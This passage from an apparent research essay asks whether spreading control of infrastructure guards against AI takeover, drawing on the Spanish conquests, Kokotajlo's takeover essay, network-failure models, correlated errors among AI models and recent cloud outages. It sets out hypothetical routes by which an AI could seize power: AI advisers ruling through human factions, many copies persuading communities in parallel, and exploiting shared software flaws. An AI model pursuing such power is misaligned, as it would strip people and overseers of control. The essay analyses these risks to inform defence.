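Central control also made disease more damaging. Smallpox probably reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and the empire's good roads may have helped it spread. The epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, and two of his other sons fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro arrived just after one of them, Atahualpa, had won. Because the succession was a single point of failure, the epidemic had destabilized the empire before the Spanish attacked.

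Terrain and mobility explain part of the resistance. The Maya had long moved into the rainforest to escape trouble, and did so again to avoid the Spanish. Nomads could also move away, and became harder to catch once they had horses. The Itza kingdom had its own ruler, so it probably survived for so long more because of distance and forest than because it lacked central control.

A shortage of plunder does not explain the Mapuche case well, though it might explain why Spain left some other regions alone. Mapuche country had gold and densely populated valleys, and the Spanish badly wanted both. By one estimate, 29,000 Spanish soldiers and 60,000 auxiliaries died there between 1536 and 1662.

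The Mapuche could also combine their forces when they needed to. Assemblies of leaders elected a war chief to command them, and the warriors went home after the fighting. Because no single defeat ended the war, the Mapuche had time to adapt. One commander, Lautaro, had served with the Spanish cavalry and used what he had learned to create a Mapuche cavalry. But this system also made it harder to follow up on victories. After winning battles in 1553 and 1554, Lautaro could not finish off the weakened Spanish because his warriors celebrated at length and left.

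### Native allies

Division among the peoples under attack is the rival explanation that matters most for dispersal. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the army or less. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Publishers Weekly's review describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives.

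Cortés's allies had their own reasons to fight. The people of Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by Aztec territory, wanted to defeat an old enemy. Garfias and Sellars stress that nobody could have known that three centuries of Spanish rule would follow. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Cortés thus benefited from central control inside Tenochtitlan and from division outside it.

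After defeating the Aztec Empire, the Spanish established colonies among the Maya, but according to *Conquests*, they managed this only with the help of former Aztec warriors and other Mesoamerican allies. A dispersed society like the Maya can therefore suffer because its neighbor was centralized. Similarly, a town that runs its own waterworks might face an AI that had already captured a national government and its army.

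### Cases that cut the other way

The Taíno of the Caribbean had no central government. Hispaniola, the island now shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic, had five chiefdoms in 1492, according to Brewminate's *The Iberian Conquest of the Americas in the 16th Century*. Spain subdued all five within about a dozen years, and disease, forced labor and violence destroyed most of the population within a few decades. The Taíno lived in many separate communities, but they had few places to retreat to on an island and lacked weapons that could keep the Spanish away.

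The Indian Ocean was also divided among many rulers, but this did not protect it from Portugal. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports to control the trade passing through them. He did not need to conquer the empires behind the ports, and he gained allies from local rivalries.

Mapuche independence ended when the Chilean state occupied their territory between 1861 and 1883. Chile had repeating rifles, railways and the telegraph, and it could keep an army supplied in the field in ways Spain could not. Dispersal had helped the Mapuche for about three centuries, but it did not make up for a much larger gap in technology and organization.

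Worldwide evidence also counts against a simple rule that centralized states are easier to conquer. Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016), in *Who was colonized and when*, compared non-European societies and found that those with a longer history of statehood and more advanced technology in 1500 were less likely to become colonies. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012), by the same economists, also linked colonization to a society's distance from the colonizing powers, disease environment and latitude. The Aztecs and Incas are only two cases, and both faced weapons, animals and diseases that were new to them.

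Jacob Hariri's *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (2012) helps reconcile these findings. In a passage that the political economist Blattman quotes on his blog, Hariri argues that some states were strong enough to keep Europeans out, while others had enough administration for Europeans to rule through. Less developed states were easier to colonize. A central government may therefore make defeat less likely but more complete. Japan stayed independent in the 1850s under a central government that knew an American fleet was coming and kept its ruler away from the Americans.

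### What Kokotajlo concluded about AI

Kokotajlo wrote *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* to challenge the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over, not to discuss dispersal. The essay describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which the attacker persuades people to obey. The attacker wins one fight, gains allies and uses them in the next. People join the side they expect others to join, so early victories matter more than the size of the original force.

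Kokotajlo therefore thinks an AI might take over with only moderately better technology and strategy. The conflict might be between groups of people rather than between people and robots. He imagines one human faction with AI advisers defeating the others, after which the advisers become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress the rest. He also notes that the conquistadors fought one another throughout their conquests, so rivalry among AIs might not protect people.

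Matthew Barnett replied to Kokotajlo that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. On this view, the lesson for AI concerns engineered pandemics, and the conquests are little evidence of what small advantages in strategy can achieve. Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic and that Cortés had already seized Moctezuma and found allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He argued that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 percent, they would still have been vastly stronger than the invaders on paper. Barnett objected that a society that loses 90 percent of its population does not keep working at one-tenth of its former size, because its chain of command collapses too.

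Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading several histories. His reply on timing is persuasive for Cortés but less persuasive for Pizarro, who arrived after an epidemic and during a civil war.

Other critics thought he had understated the technological gap. Steel, horses and disciplined formations, long established in Europe and Asia, were new to American armies, and together they may have given the Spanish an overwhelming advantage in open battle. If so, the conquests are weaker evidence of what a slightly superior AI could do. Another commenter suggested that the empires should have fought as a rebellious province would, with ambushes and sieges, instead of the open battles they were used to winning.

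Kokotajlo's account supports dispersal but also points to a risk. An attacker who gains power by recruiting one faction against another benefits when independent parties distrust each other. Separate operators are safer if they have agreed beforehand to help one another and to report any offer to turn them against each other.

### Zomia and the limits of distance

Besides Switzerland, Buterin names "historically quasi-anarchist Zomia" as a model for d/acc. Zomia is the highland region from Vietnam to northeastern India, which covers 2.5 million square kilometers and has about 100 million people. Scott (2009), in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, argues that many of its peoples descend from those who fled slavery, conscription and taxes in the valley kingdoms over a period of two thousand years. They lived in scattered groups, moved often and grew crops that suited this life. In his account,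 these habits kept states away and stopped new ones from forming among them.

Scott even treats the hill peoples' lack of writing as partly a choice, because rulers need lists of people and fields before they can tax or draft anyone. The Akha, one of these peoples, tell of an oppressive king whose great crime was starting a yearly census. The Aztec tribute system was likewise valuable to the Spanish because it already established who owed what.

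Scott calls his thesis controversial and warns that it makes little sense after the Second World War, when "distance-demolishing technologies" such as railways, all-weather roads, aircraft, telephones and information technology let states reach the hills. An AI would have all of these from the start. Zomia is therefore a weak precedent for modern infrastructure. A town that wants electricity and clean water cannot move its pumps into the forest when an attacker comes, and few people would accept Zomia's way of life in exchange for safety.

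### An attacker that can be in many places

The conquistadors were few, which limited what they could do against peoples with no central authority, because an expedition could not negotiate with dozens of chiefs at once. Washington State Magazine notes that colonists lived mainly in cities and that most native people met Spaniards only occasionally. Priests were so scarce that they traveled from village to village.

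An AI can run many copies of itself. If winning over one community takes two months, a single party of envoys would need 50 years to win over 300 communities one after another. An AI with 300 copies could approach them all at once and finish in two months. The copies could also share what they learned each day, whereas Pizarro learned from Cortés's example only years later. The delay that let the Mapuche acquire horses and change their tactics might almost disappear.

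Copies need computers to run on, however, and an AI that talks to everyone at once gives more people a chance to notice and raise the alarm. Copies alone also could not force a town to obey if it had kept its own power and water. Spain had to send soldiers to Araucanía, and an AI would need robots or human followers.

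## Models and experiments on when spreading control protects

In a mathematical model, a researcher can isolate the effect of central control by rearranging a network and leaving everything else unchanged. Comparing the Spanish conquests can't isolate it, because too much else differed from case to case. Engineers have also tested experimentally whether separately built systems fail separately, as most arguments for dispersal assume.

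### Links per station

Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, studied how several hundred military stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. He compared a star, where every station connects to a single center, with a grid, where each station connects to its neighbors and relays messages. Destroying the center of a star stops all communication, but a grid has no such point, so its survival depends on how many links it has.

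Baran described how densely a network is linked by its redundancy level, which in a very large grid equals the number of links per station. At level one, the network has just enough links to connect every station. He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and counted a station as a survivor only if it could still reach the largest surviving group. With three or four links per station, the grid lost almost no stations beyond those the weapons destroyed, even under very heavy attacks. More links than that added little protection. Once the damage passed a certain point, the network quickly broke into disconnected groups.

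Cutting a grid in two takes many weapons because the attacker must destroy every link across the middle. If there are 32 such links and each weapon has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, the attacker needs 288 weapons for a better than 90 percent chance of success. Even then, almost half of the original stations could still be in contact with one another.

These results depended on how the stations chose routes. In Baran's main simulations, a message could take any surviving path. When he gave each pair of stations only three fixed, separate paths, the network lost much more of its capacity. He also found that stations could use recent traffic to choose efficient routes without a central control point, so the design spread out control as well as equipment.

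Two years earlier, Baran's *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962) had stated that survival can improve exponentially as a planner adds elements, but only if the damage strikes each added element more or less independently. Bombs aimed at widely separated stations roughly meet this condition, but a flaw in a switching program that every station runs does not.

### Networks with hubs

Unlike Baran's grid, many real networks grow without a deliberate design. New points tend to connect to points that already have many links, much as a new airline route usually starts or ends at a big airport. These networks end up with a few hubs and many points with few links.

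*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared a network with a few highly connected hubs to one in which every point had roughly the same number of links. Both had 10,000 points and 20,000 links. Removing up to 5 percent of the points at random from the network with hubs did not change the average distance between the remaining points, because most of the lost points had few links. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled the distance, and removing about 18 percent in this way broke the network into isolated pieces. The even network held together until about 28 percent of its points were gone, and it made little difference whether they were removed at random or by number of links.

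They then ran the same test on a map of the Internet, which showed 6,209 interconnected networks at the time. Removing a random 2.5 percent of the networks had no effect on the average distance between them, while removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it. The Internet began to break up when they had removed about 3 percent of its networks, starting with the best-connected. A system that has survived decades of accidents can therefore still be easy to break deliberately.

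The map has changed since 2000. The calculation also probably understates the danger because it considers hubs being cut out of the network, whereas a captured hub can keep working while the attacker reads or alters what passes through it. Some hubs don't appear on a map of cables or pipes, such as a contractor with remote access to many waterworks.

### Networks that depend on one another

Infrastructure networks also rely on one another. Power stations take instructions from computers, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each point needs one particular partner in the other. If some power stations fail, their partner computers fail too. This splits the computer network, and any computer outside its largest connected part stops working. The power stations that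 relied on those computers then fail, which splits the power network further, and the process repeats until the failures stop or nothing is left working.

The researchers worked out exactly when this destroys both networks, assuming random links within each. A single network keeps a large connected part as long as more than 1/*k* of its points remain, where *k* is the average number of links per point. A pair of interdependent networks needs more than 2.4554/*k*. With four links per point, a single network can lose up to 75 percent of its points before it falls apart, but the pair collapses after losing about 39 percent.

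Interdependent networks also fail abruptly, while a lone network shrinks continuously as it loses points, according to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). In the four-link example, nearly a third of all points still work just above the threshold, and practically none work just below it. Hubs no longer help against accidents, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected point in the other.

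A country could thus divide its electricity supply among hundreds of operators and still be vulnerable to sudden collapse if each operator needed the telephone network and the telephone network needed mains power. But Buldyrev's model leaves out backups, such as water towers and batteries, that let a point keep working for a while without its partner. The cascade may end before the backups run out.

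More realistic models can reverse the conclusion that coupling networks makes them more vulnerable. In *Reducing cascading failure risk by increasing infrastructure network interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) modeled a smart power grid coupled to a communication system. Closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. They concluded that connecting networks with complementary abilities can help as long as designers limit the ways failures can pass between them.

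In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) report that some connection between networks can be better than none or a great deal. In their model, grains of sand stand for load and fall at random onto the points of a network. Each point can hold a limited number of grains. When it reaches that limit, it sheds its sand onto its neighbors, which may overflow in turn. Most of these avalanches are small, but a few spread across nearly the whole network, as blackouts sometimes do.

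One simulation study used two networks of 2,000 points each and varied the share of points with a link to the other network. As this share rose from 0.1 percent to about 7.5 percent, the chance that an avalanche would overwhelm more than half of a given network fell by 70 percent, because the other network absorbed some of the load. With more links than that, the chance rose again, because avalanches could spread more easily from the other network. Sparse links gave similar benefits in simulations of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which have 439 and 504 connection points and only eight lines between them.

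The best number of links for one network was not the best for both. The largest avalanches across the two networks combined grew as the researchers added links, mainly because the new links let the system carry more load. A network with less capacity than its neighbor also did best with fewer links. Independent owners who each protect their own grid could therefore make a nationwide blackout larger.

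The sandpile model leaves out the laws that govern electric current, as Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the model, connecting grids helps mainly because a neighbor can relieve a grid by taking on its excess load, but malware that spreads to a neighbor also remains where it started. The model is therefore no evidence that some connection between grids keeps an attacker out better than none.

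### Ten regions in place of one hub

These models treat each point as working or broken. In a takeover, it also matters how many points the attacker can command. Suppose a single hub controls a country's electricity, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of capturing it. The government then replaces the hub with ten regional operators. They have smaller budgets and fewer specialists, so the attacker has a 30 percent chance of capturing each one. The attacker must capture six to control the system.

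If the attempts succeed or fail independently, we can add up the chances of capturing exactly six, seven, eight, nine or ten regions. There are 210 ways to choose six regions out of ten, and each has a probability of 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴, so the chance of capturing exactly six is 0.037. The chance of capturing seven or more adds about 0.011, for a total of 0.047. Dispersal cuts the risk by about half, even though each region is three times as likely to be captured as the hub.

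Small changes in these assumptions would erase the advantage. If capturing five regions were enough for control, the risk would be 0.15, higher than the hub's. The advantage would also disappear if the chance of capturing each region were slightly above 0.35 instead of 0.30. But if the regions could defend themselves as well as the hub does, the risk would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Helping small operators defend themselves may therefore be worth more than creating additional ones.

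Now let *c* be the probability that the attacker finds a flaw that all ten regions share and that hands over every one of them. The total risk becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.047.

When *c* is 0.01, the risk is 0.057, well below the hub's 0.10. The two risks are equal when *c* is about 0.055, and above that the country is safer with the hub. Adding more regions would reduce the 0.047 but could never bring the total risk below *c*.

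An attacker that only wants a foothold needs to breach just one region. Its chance of breaching at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97, compared with 0.10 for the hub. Whether that foothold would help a rogue AI depends on the computers in the regional control room.

So far the attacker has had one try at each target, which means ten tries against the regions and one against the hub. If tries are scarce, this comparison understates the benefit of dispersal. An attacker limited to ten tries in total has a 65 percent chance of capturing the hub but still only a 4.7 percent chance of capturing six regions. On average, capturing the hub takes ten tries and capturing six regions takes 20.

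Doubling the work might stop a small group of human hackers, but it might matter much less to an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself. Suppose each target's login system allows one try a day and the attacker tries every target daily. After two days, the chance of capturing the hub is 19 percent and the chance of capturing six regions is 40 percent. After three days, the figures are 27 and 77 percent. In this example, dispersal makes capture faster because the attacker can work on all the regions at once.

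This assumes that the tries are independent and that nobody notices the failures. But twenty tries would include about 14 failures, compared with nine for the hub, and any of them could expose the attacker. The advantage of dispersal against a persistent attacker depends heavily on whether operators detect failed attacks and respond to them.

### Programs that different people wrote

The formula shows how much depends on *c* but doesn't give its value. Engineers have studied a closely related question since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails rarely and independently, two will almost never fail on the same input.

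Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

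Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one particular Irvine program also failed on all of them.

People working separately tend to get the same parts of a problem wrong because some parts are harder than others. Several students who had to check whether three points lie on a straight line forgot one of the possible arrangements. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but computer rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. Neither mistake came from the instructions.

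Algirdas Avizienis, one of the technique's inventors, and his former students objected that the experiment used classroom programmers, too little testing and no rigorous development method, and argued that good practice would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where the critics had published failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults seem unrelated. Researchers led by David Eckhardt at NASA had meanwhile tested 20 programs from four universities and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

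In Knight and Leveson's experiment, using separate versions of a program reduced failures substantially, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. A single program failed on 0.07 percent of cases on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004 percent, about one-eighteenth as often. Given the individual failure rates, a vote among programs that failed independently would have failed on about 0.0001 percent.

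An operator also cannot easily check the independence assumption before relying on it. US regulators require critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. Takeover presents a similar problem because nobody can observe enough attempts to estimate *c*.

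### Different AI models, similar mistakes

AI now makes it cheap to produce separate versions of a program, and in June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original instructions to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. More than half of these never failed in a million cases, but two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

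Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' systems.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of all possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but the details suggest that voting corrected one program's errors well and did nothing about an error that most of the voters shared. More than half of all individual failures came from a single program, which failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a trio could usually outvote it. The worst trios still failed 419 times, about as often as a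 typical program with the geometrical mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems, 12 models and five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible improvement. Changing the instructions or the programming language made much less difference than changing the model.

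Some pairs of models overlapped much less in their failures than others did, so a buyer who compares failure patterns can get more diversity than one who just picks several well-known brands. But the overlap increased on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a program must accept, and attackers often look for such inputs.

AI models also make similar mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random guessing would produce 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Progress may therefore be making the leading systems more alike. When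 one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9 percent of the time, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers would tempt anybody. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Asking all three models was only slightly more informative than asking one.

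In some cases a vote among models is less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but it was often outvoted.

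Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms that each picked an AI model at random, used it to rank the same job applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20 percent of applicants received no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 percent would have been shut out. Firms may rightly agree about weak candidates, so the gap does not measure error alone, but it does show that separate owners with different AI systems can end up making much the same decision.

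Shared errors also make it less useful to have one AI watch another, because the monitor can miss the same things as the system it watches. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

These results support Abram Demski's doubt that more AI companies would mean much more variety. However, the experiments measured mistakes about law, code and forecasts, not goals. Two models that misunderstand the same statute would not necessarily both try to seize power, or help each other do it. Shared errors are a reason to doubt that the models' loyalties are independent, but we can't infer from them how strongly those loyalties are linked.

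### The same flaws in AI-written code

Infrastructure can also acquire a shared flaw when its operators use programs written by AI. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers gave three models identical requests for simple automation tools, and the resulting programs had largely the same weaknesses. Every folder-watching program, for example, had a flaw that could let someone who changed its settings reach files outside the intended folder. Only three weaknesses were unique to one model.

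The pattern also appears on a larger scale. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 percent of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made similar kinds of errors at similar rates. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. It found almost identical insecure code in unrelated projects, apparently because their developers had used the same AI models.

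If ten regional operators each ask an AI to write their control software, they might all acquire the same weakness without buying the same product, and an inventory of suppliers would not reveal it. The exposure may be limited so far, since *AI Code in the Wild* found that people still wrote most core logic and security settings, but its data end in 2025. It also found that defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files and projects when human review was superficial.

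AI could also reduce shared flaws if operators used it to find and repair them. The worked example suggests that operators need to bring *c* well below 0.055, which they can do without making their systems completely different from one another.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

The main thing missing from these models and experiments is an opponent who learns. Baran spread his simulated attack evenly over the stations. Albert and colleagues removed hubs from a fixed list, without simulating any rerouting or repair. Knight and Leveson used random inputs, which they thought equivalent to about twenty years of operation. A shared failure that occurs in one of a thousand random cases is rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who discovers it can trigger it every time.

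The value of *c* would not stay fixed either. The more operators share a product, the more an attacker gains by studying it. If each month of searching has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that all ten regions share, the cumulative chance passes 0.055 in the sixth month. The attacker would probably make progress against a central hub in that time too, so the comparison depends on which defenders find and fix their flaws faster.

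Capturing one region can also make the others easier to capture. Suppose the attacker tries the ten regions one at a time, and its first success reveals passwords or methods that raise its chance against each remaining region from 30 to 50 percent. Its chance of capturing six then rises from 4.7 to 27 percent, nearly three times the risk with the hub. The attackers who hit water utilities in July 2026 may have benefited in this way.

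Defenders can learn as well. If the first capture alerts the other operators and they cut remote access, lowering the attacker's chance against each remaining region to 10 percent, the risk falls to about 1 in 2,500. The number of regions and their initial defenses are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk depends on whether the attacker or the remaining operators make better use of the first break-in.

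If the attacker strikes all ten regions at once, neither side can learn this way, and the risk with independent defenses is again 0.047. An attacker that had found a flaw common to all ten would have good reason to do this, because otherwise the first victim could warn the others.

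## Outages of shared digital services and software that works without them

Companies that run large digital systems already keep spares in many places, but in several recent outages the spares failed together. Their published accounts of these outages show how shared flaws and chain reactions disrupt systems that millions of people use.

Some of these failures hit shared services such as online email, where many customers use a single running system over a network. When a shared service fails, all its customers lose it and only the operator can repair it. Other software runs on each customer's own computers. One copy can crash without affecting the rest, but a faulty update from the publisher can crash them all.

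### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

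CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a miscount. Falcon regularly receives small files that describe new methods of attack. One type of file could set conditions for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for more than four months because every earlier file of this type accepted any value for the 21st. The July 19 file was the first to require a particular value. Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed because part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it also assumed that the program would supply 21 values.

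CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were all Macs and Linux machines. An organization that used several operating systems therefore kept some of its computers running, which is the benefit engineers expect from diversity.

Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that staff had to start them in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the file. By July 29, ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

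The crashed computers belonged to many owners in many places, but they all received updates from a single publisher, CrowdStrike. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main program but not on the small files, which CrowdStrike did not release in stages. The company has since begun sending these files to a small group of machines first and letting customers decide when and where to install them. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines and stopped when those failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

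The harm the crashes did to essential services is harder to estimate. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions to nearly 1,100 online services at 759 hospitals, but the researchers classed 58.5 percent of those services as nonclinical or could not categorize them. They also measured whether services responded over the internet, not whether patients were harmed.

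### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and storage to other companies. Its Northern Virginia region had a series of failures that began late on October 19, 2025, and lasted about 14.5 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces them to the automatic system that maintains the directory entries computers use to find DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on.

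One program wrote plans that listed which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program applied the plans, each in a separate group of data centers so that if one failed, the others could carry on. Just before the outage, one copy was long delayed in applying an old plan. Another copy applied a much newer plan and then started deleting outdated ones. Meanwhile, the slow copy had checked only at the start whether its plan was the latest, so it replaced the new plan with the old one. The cleanup then deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB's main entry for the region empty. None of the copies could repair the entry, so staff had to do it by hand.

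The failure required two copies working at the same time, so redundancy was part of the cause. A cleanup program also caused a six-hour outage in February 2026 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses.

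Amazon's staff restored the directory in under three hours, but the after-effects lasted almost twelve more. While the database was down, the system that starts new virtual machines had lost contact with many of its physical servers. When the database came back, so many servers needed to re-register at once that their requests expired before the system could finish them. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks wrongly flagged healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. The cascade resembles those in the interdependent networks that Buldyrev and colleagues modeled, except that it continued after engineers had fixed the original fault.

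Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although the copies fell behind. But some customers could not sign in to regions far from Virginia, because some of Amazon's sign-in functions depended on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers of Amazon's Redshift data service in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because a defect made Redshift check those logins in Virginia.

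The outage also took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Signal, one of Buterin's sanctuary technologies, encrypts messages so that server operators cannot read them, but it cannot deliver them when the servers are down.

Amazon's customer support site switched to another region as planned, and its designers had prepared for the system that looks up account details to stop responding. But that system returned wrong information instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. In a takeover, an attacker who captures a component can make it return wrong information deliberately, so a backup that starts only when a component stops responding offers little protection.

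### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, users around the world lost access to email and other Microsoft 365 services. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, Microsoft then spent another twelve hours monitoring the system and clearing a backlog of messages before declaring the incident resolved.

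An update that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateways, the servers that pass users' requests to the email system, caused the outage. Under heavy load, a bug in the update made tasks on a server wait for one another until it ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft had tested the update mainly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the bug did less harm (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

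The bug stayed dormant for more than three months. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says three conditions together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The gateways could normally have handled all three. Constantin, who draws on the preliminary report, puts the reduction in capacity at nearly 14 percent. If traffic spreads evenly, that raises the load on each remaining server by about 16 percent.

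When a server failed, its traffic moved to a working one, which the bug then disabled too. At the worst point, less than two hours in, over 80 percent of the gateways had stopped responding. With four-fifths of the servers gone, each remaining server would have to carry five times its usual load. Overloads spread similarly in the sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues.

Microsoft usually reverses a bad update by returning to the previous version, but during a global Outlook outage its rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made several months earlier. Restarted servers failed again under the backlog of traffic. Engineers eventually wrote a new update that restored the old behavior. Some emails never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

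A Microsoft Outlook outage in 2026 reached 74 countries and affected governments, courts, universities and hospitals. The effects depended partly on whether an organization had another way to do its work. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that city employees in Austin, Texas, could not send or receive email. The UK Supreme Court could not receive email either, but its online portal and contact forms still worked. Baltimore said that city services were operating normally, and a Toronto hospital network said the same of patient care. The organizations gave these accounts themselves, during the outage.

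### Why an accident is only partial evidence about an attack

Accidental outages can reveal dependencies that users did not know about. Few Redshift customers in other regions can have known before October 2025 that their logins relied on the Virginia region. Outages also show the minimum reach of a shared flaw. Anyone able to send a similar file through CrowdStrike's update system in July 2024 could have disabled at least 8.5 million computers.

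We cannot infer from an accidental outage how likely an attacker is to succeed or how long the damage would last. CrowdStrike, Amazon and Microsoft all kept control of their own systems, and nobody tried to stop their repairs. An attacker might destroy backups, steal the repair staff's passwords or strike again during the recovery. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that have to switch to emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average. That average excludes attacks that failed or did little damage, so it does not measure how long a typical attack disrupts a hospital.

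Some outages result from deliberate attacks, such as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Haranas describes damage to buildings, loss of power, and further damage from the water used to fight fires. Weeks later, more drone activity disrupted the region's data centers again. Customers moved their work to other Amazon data centers, so having sites in many places helped even though one company controlled them all. It would have helped less against an attacker who had taken over Amazon's central controls.

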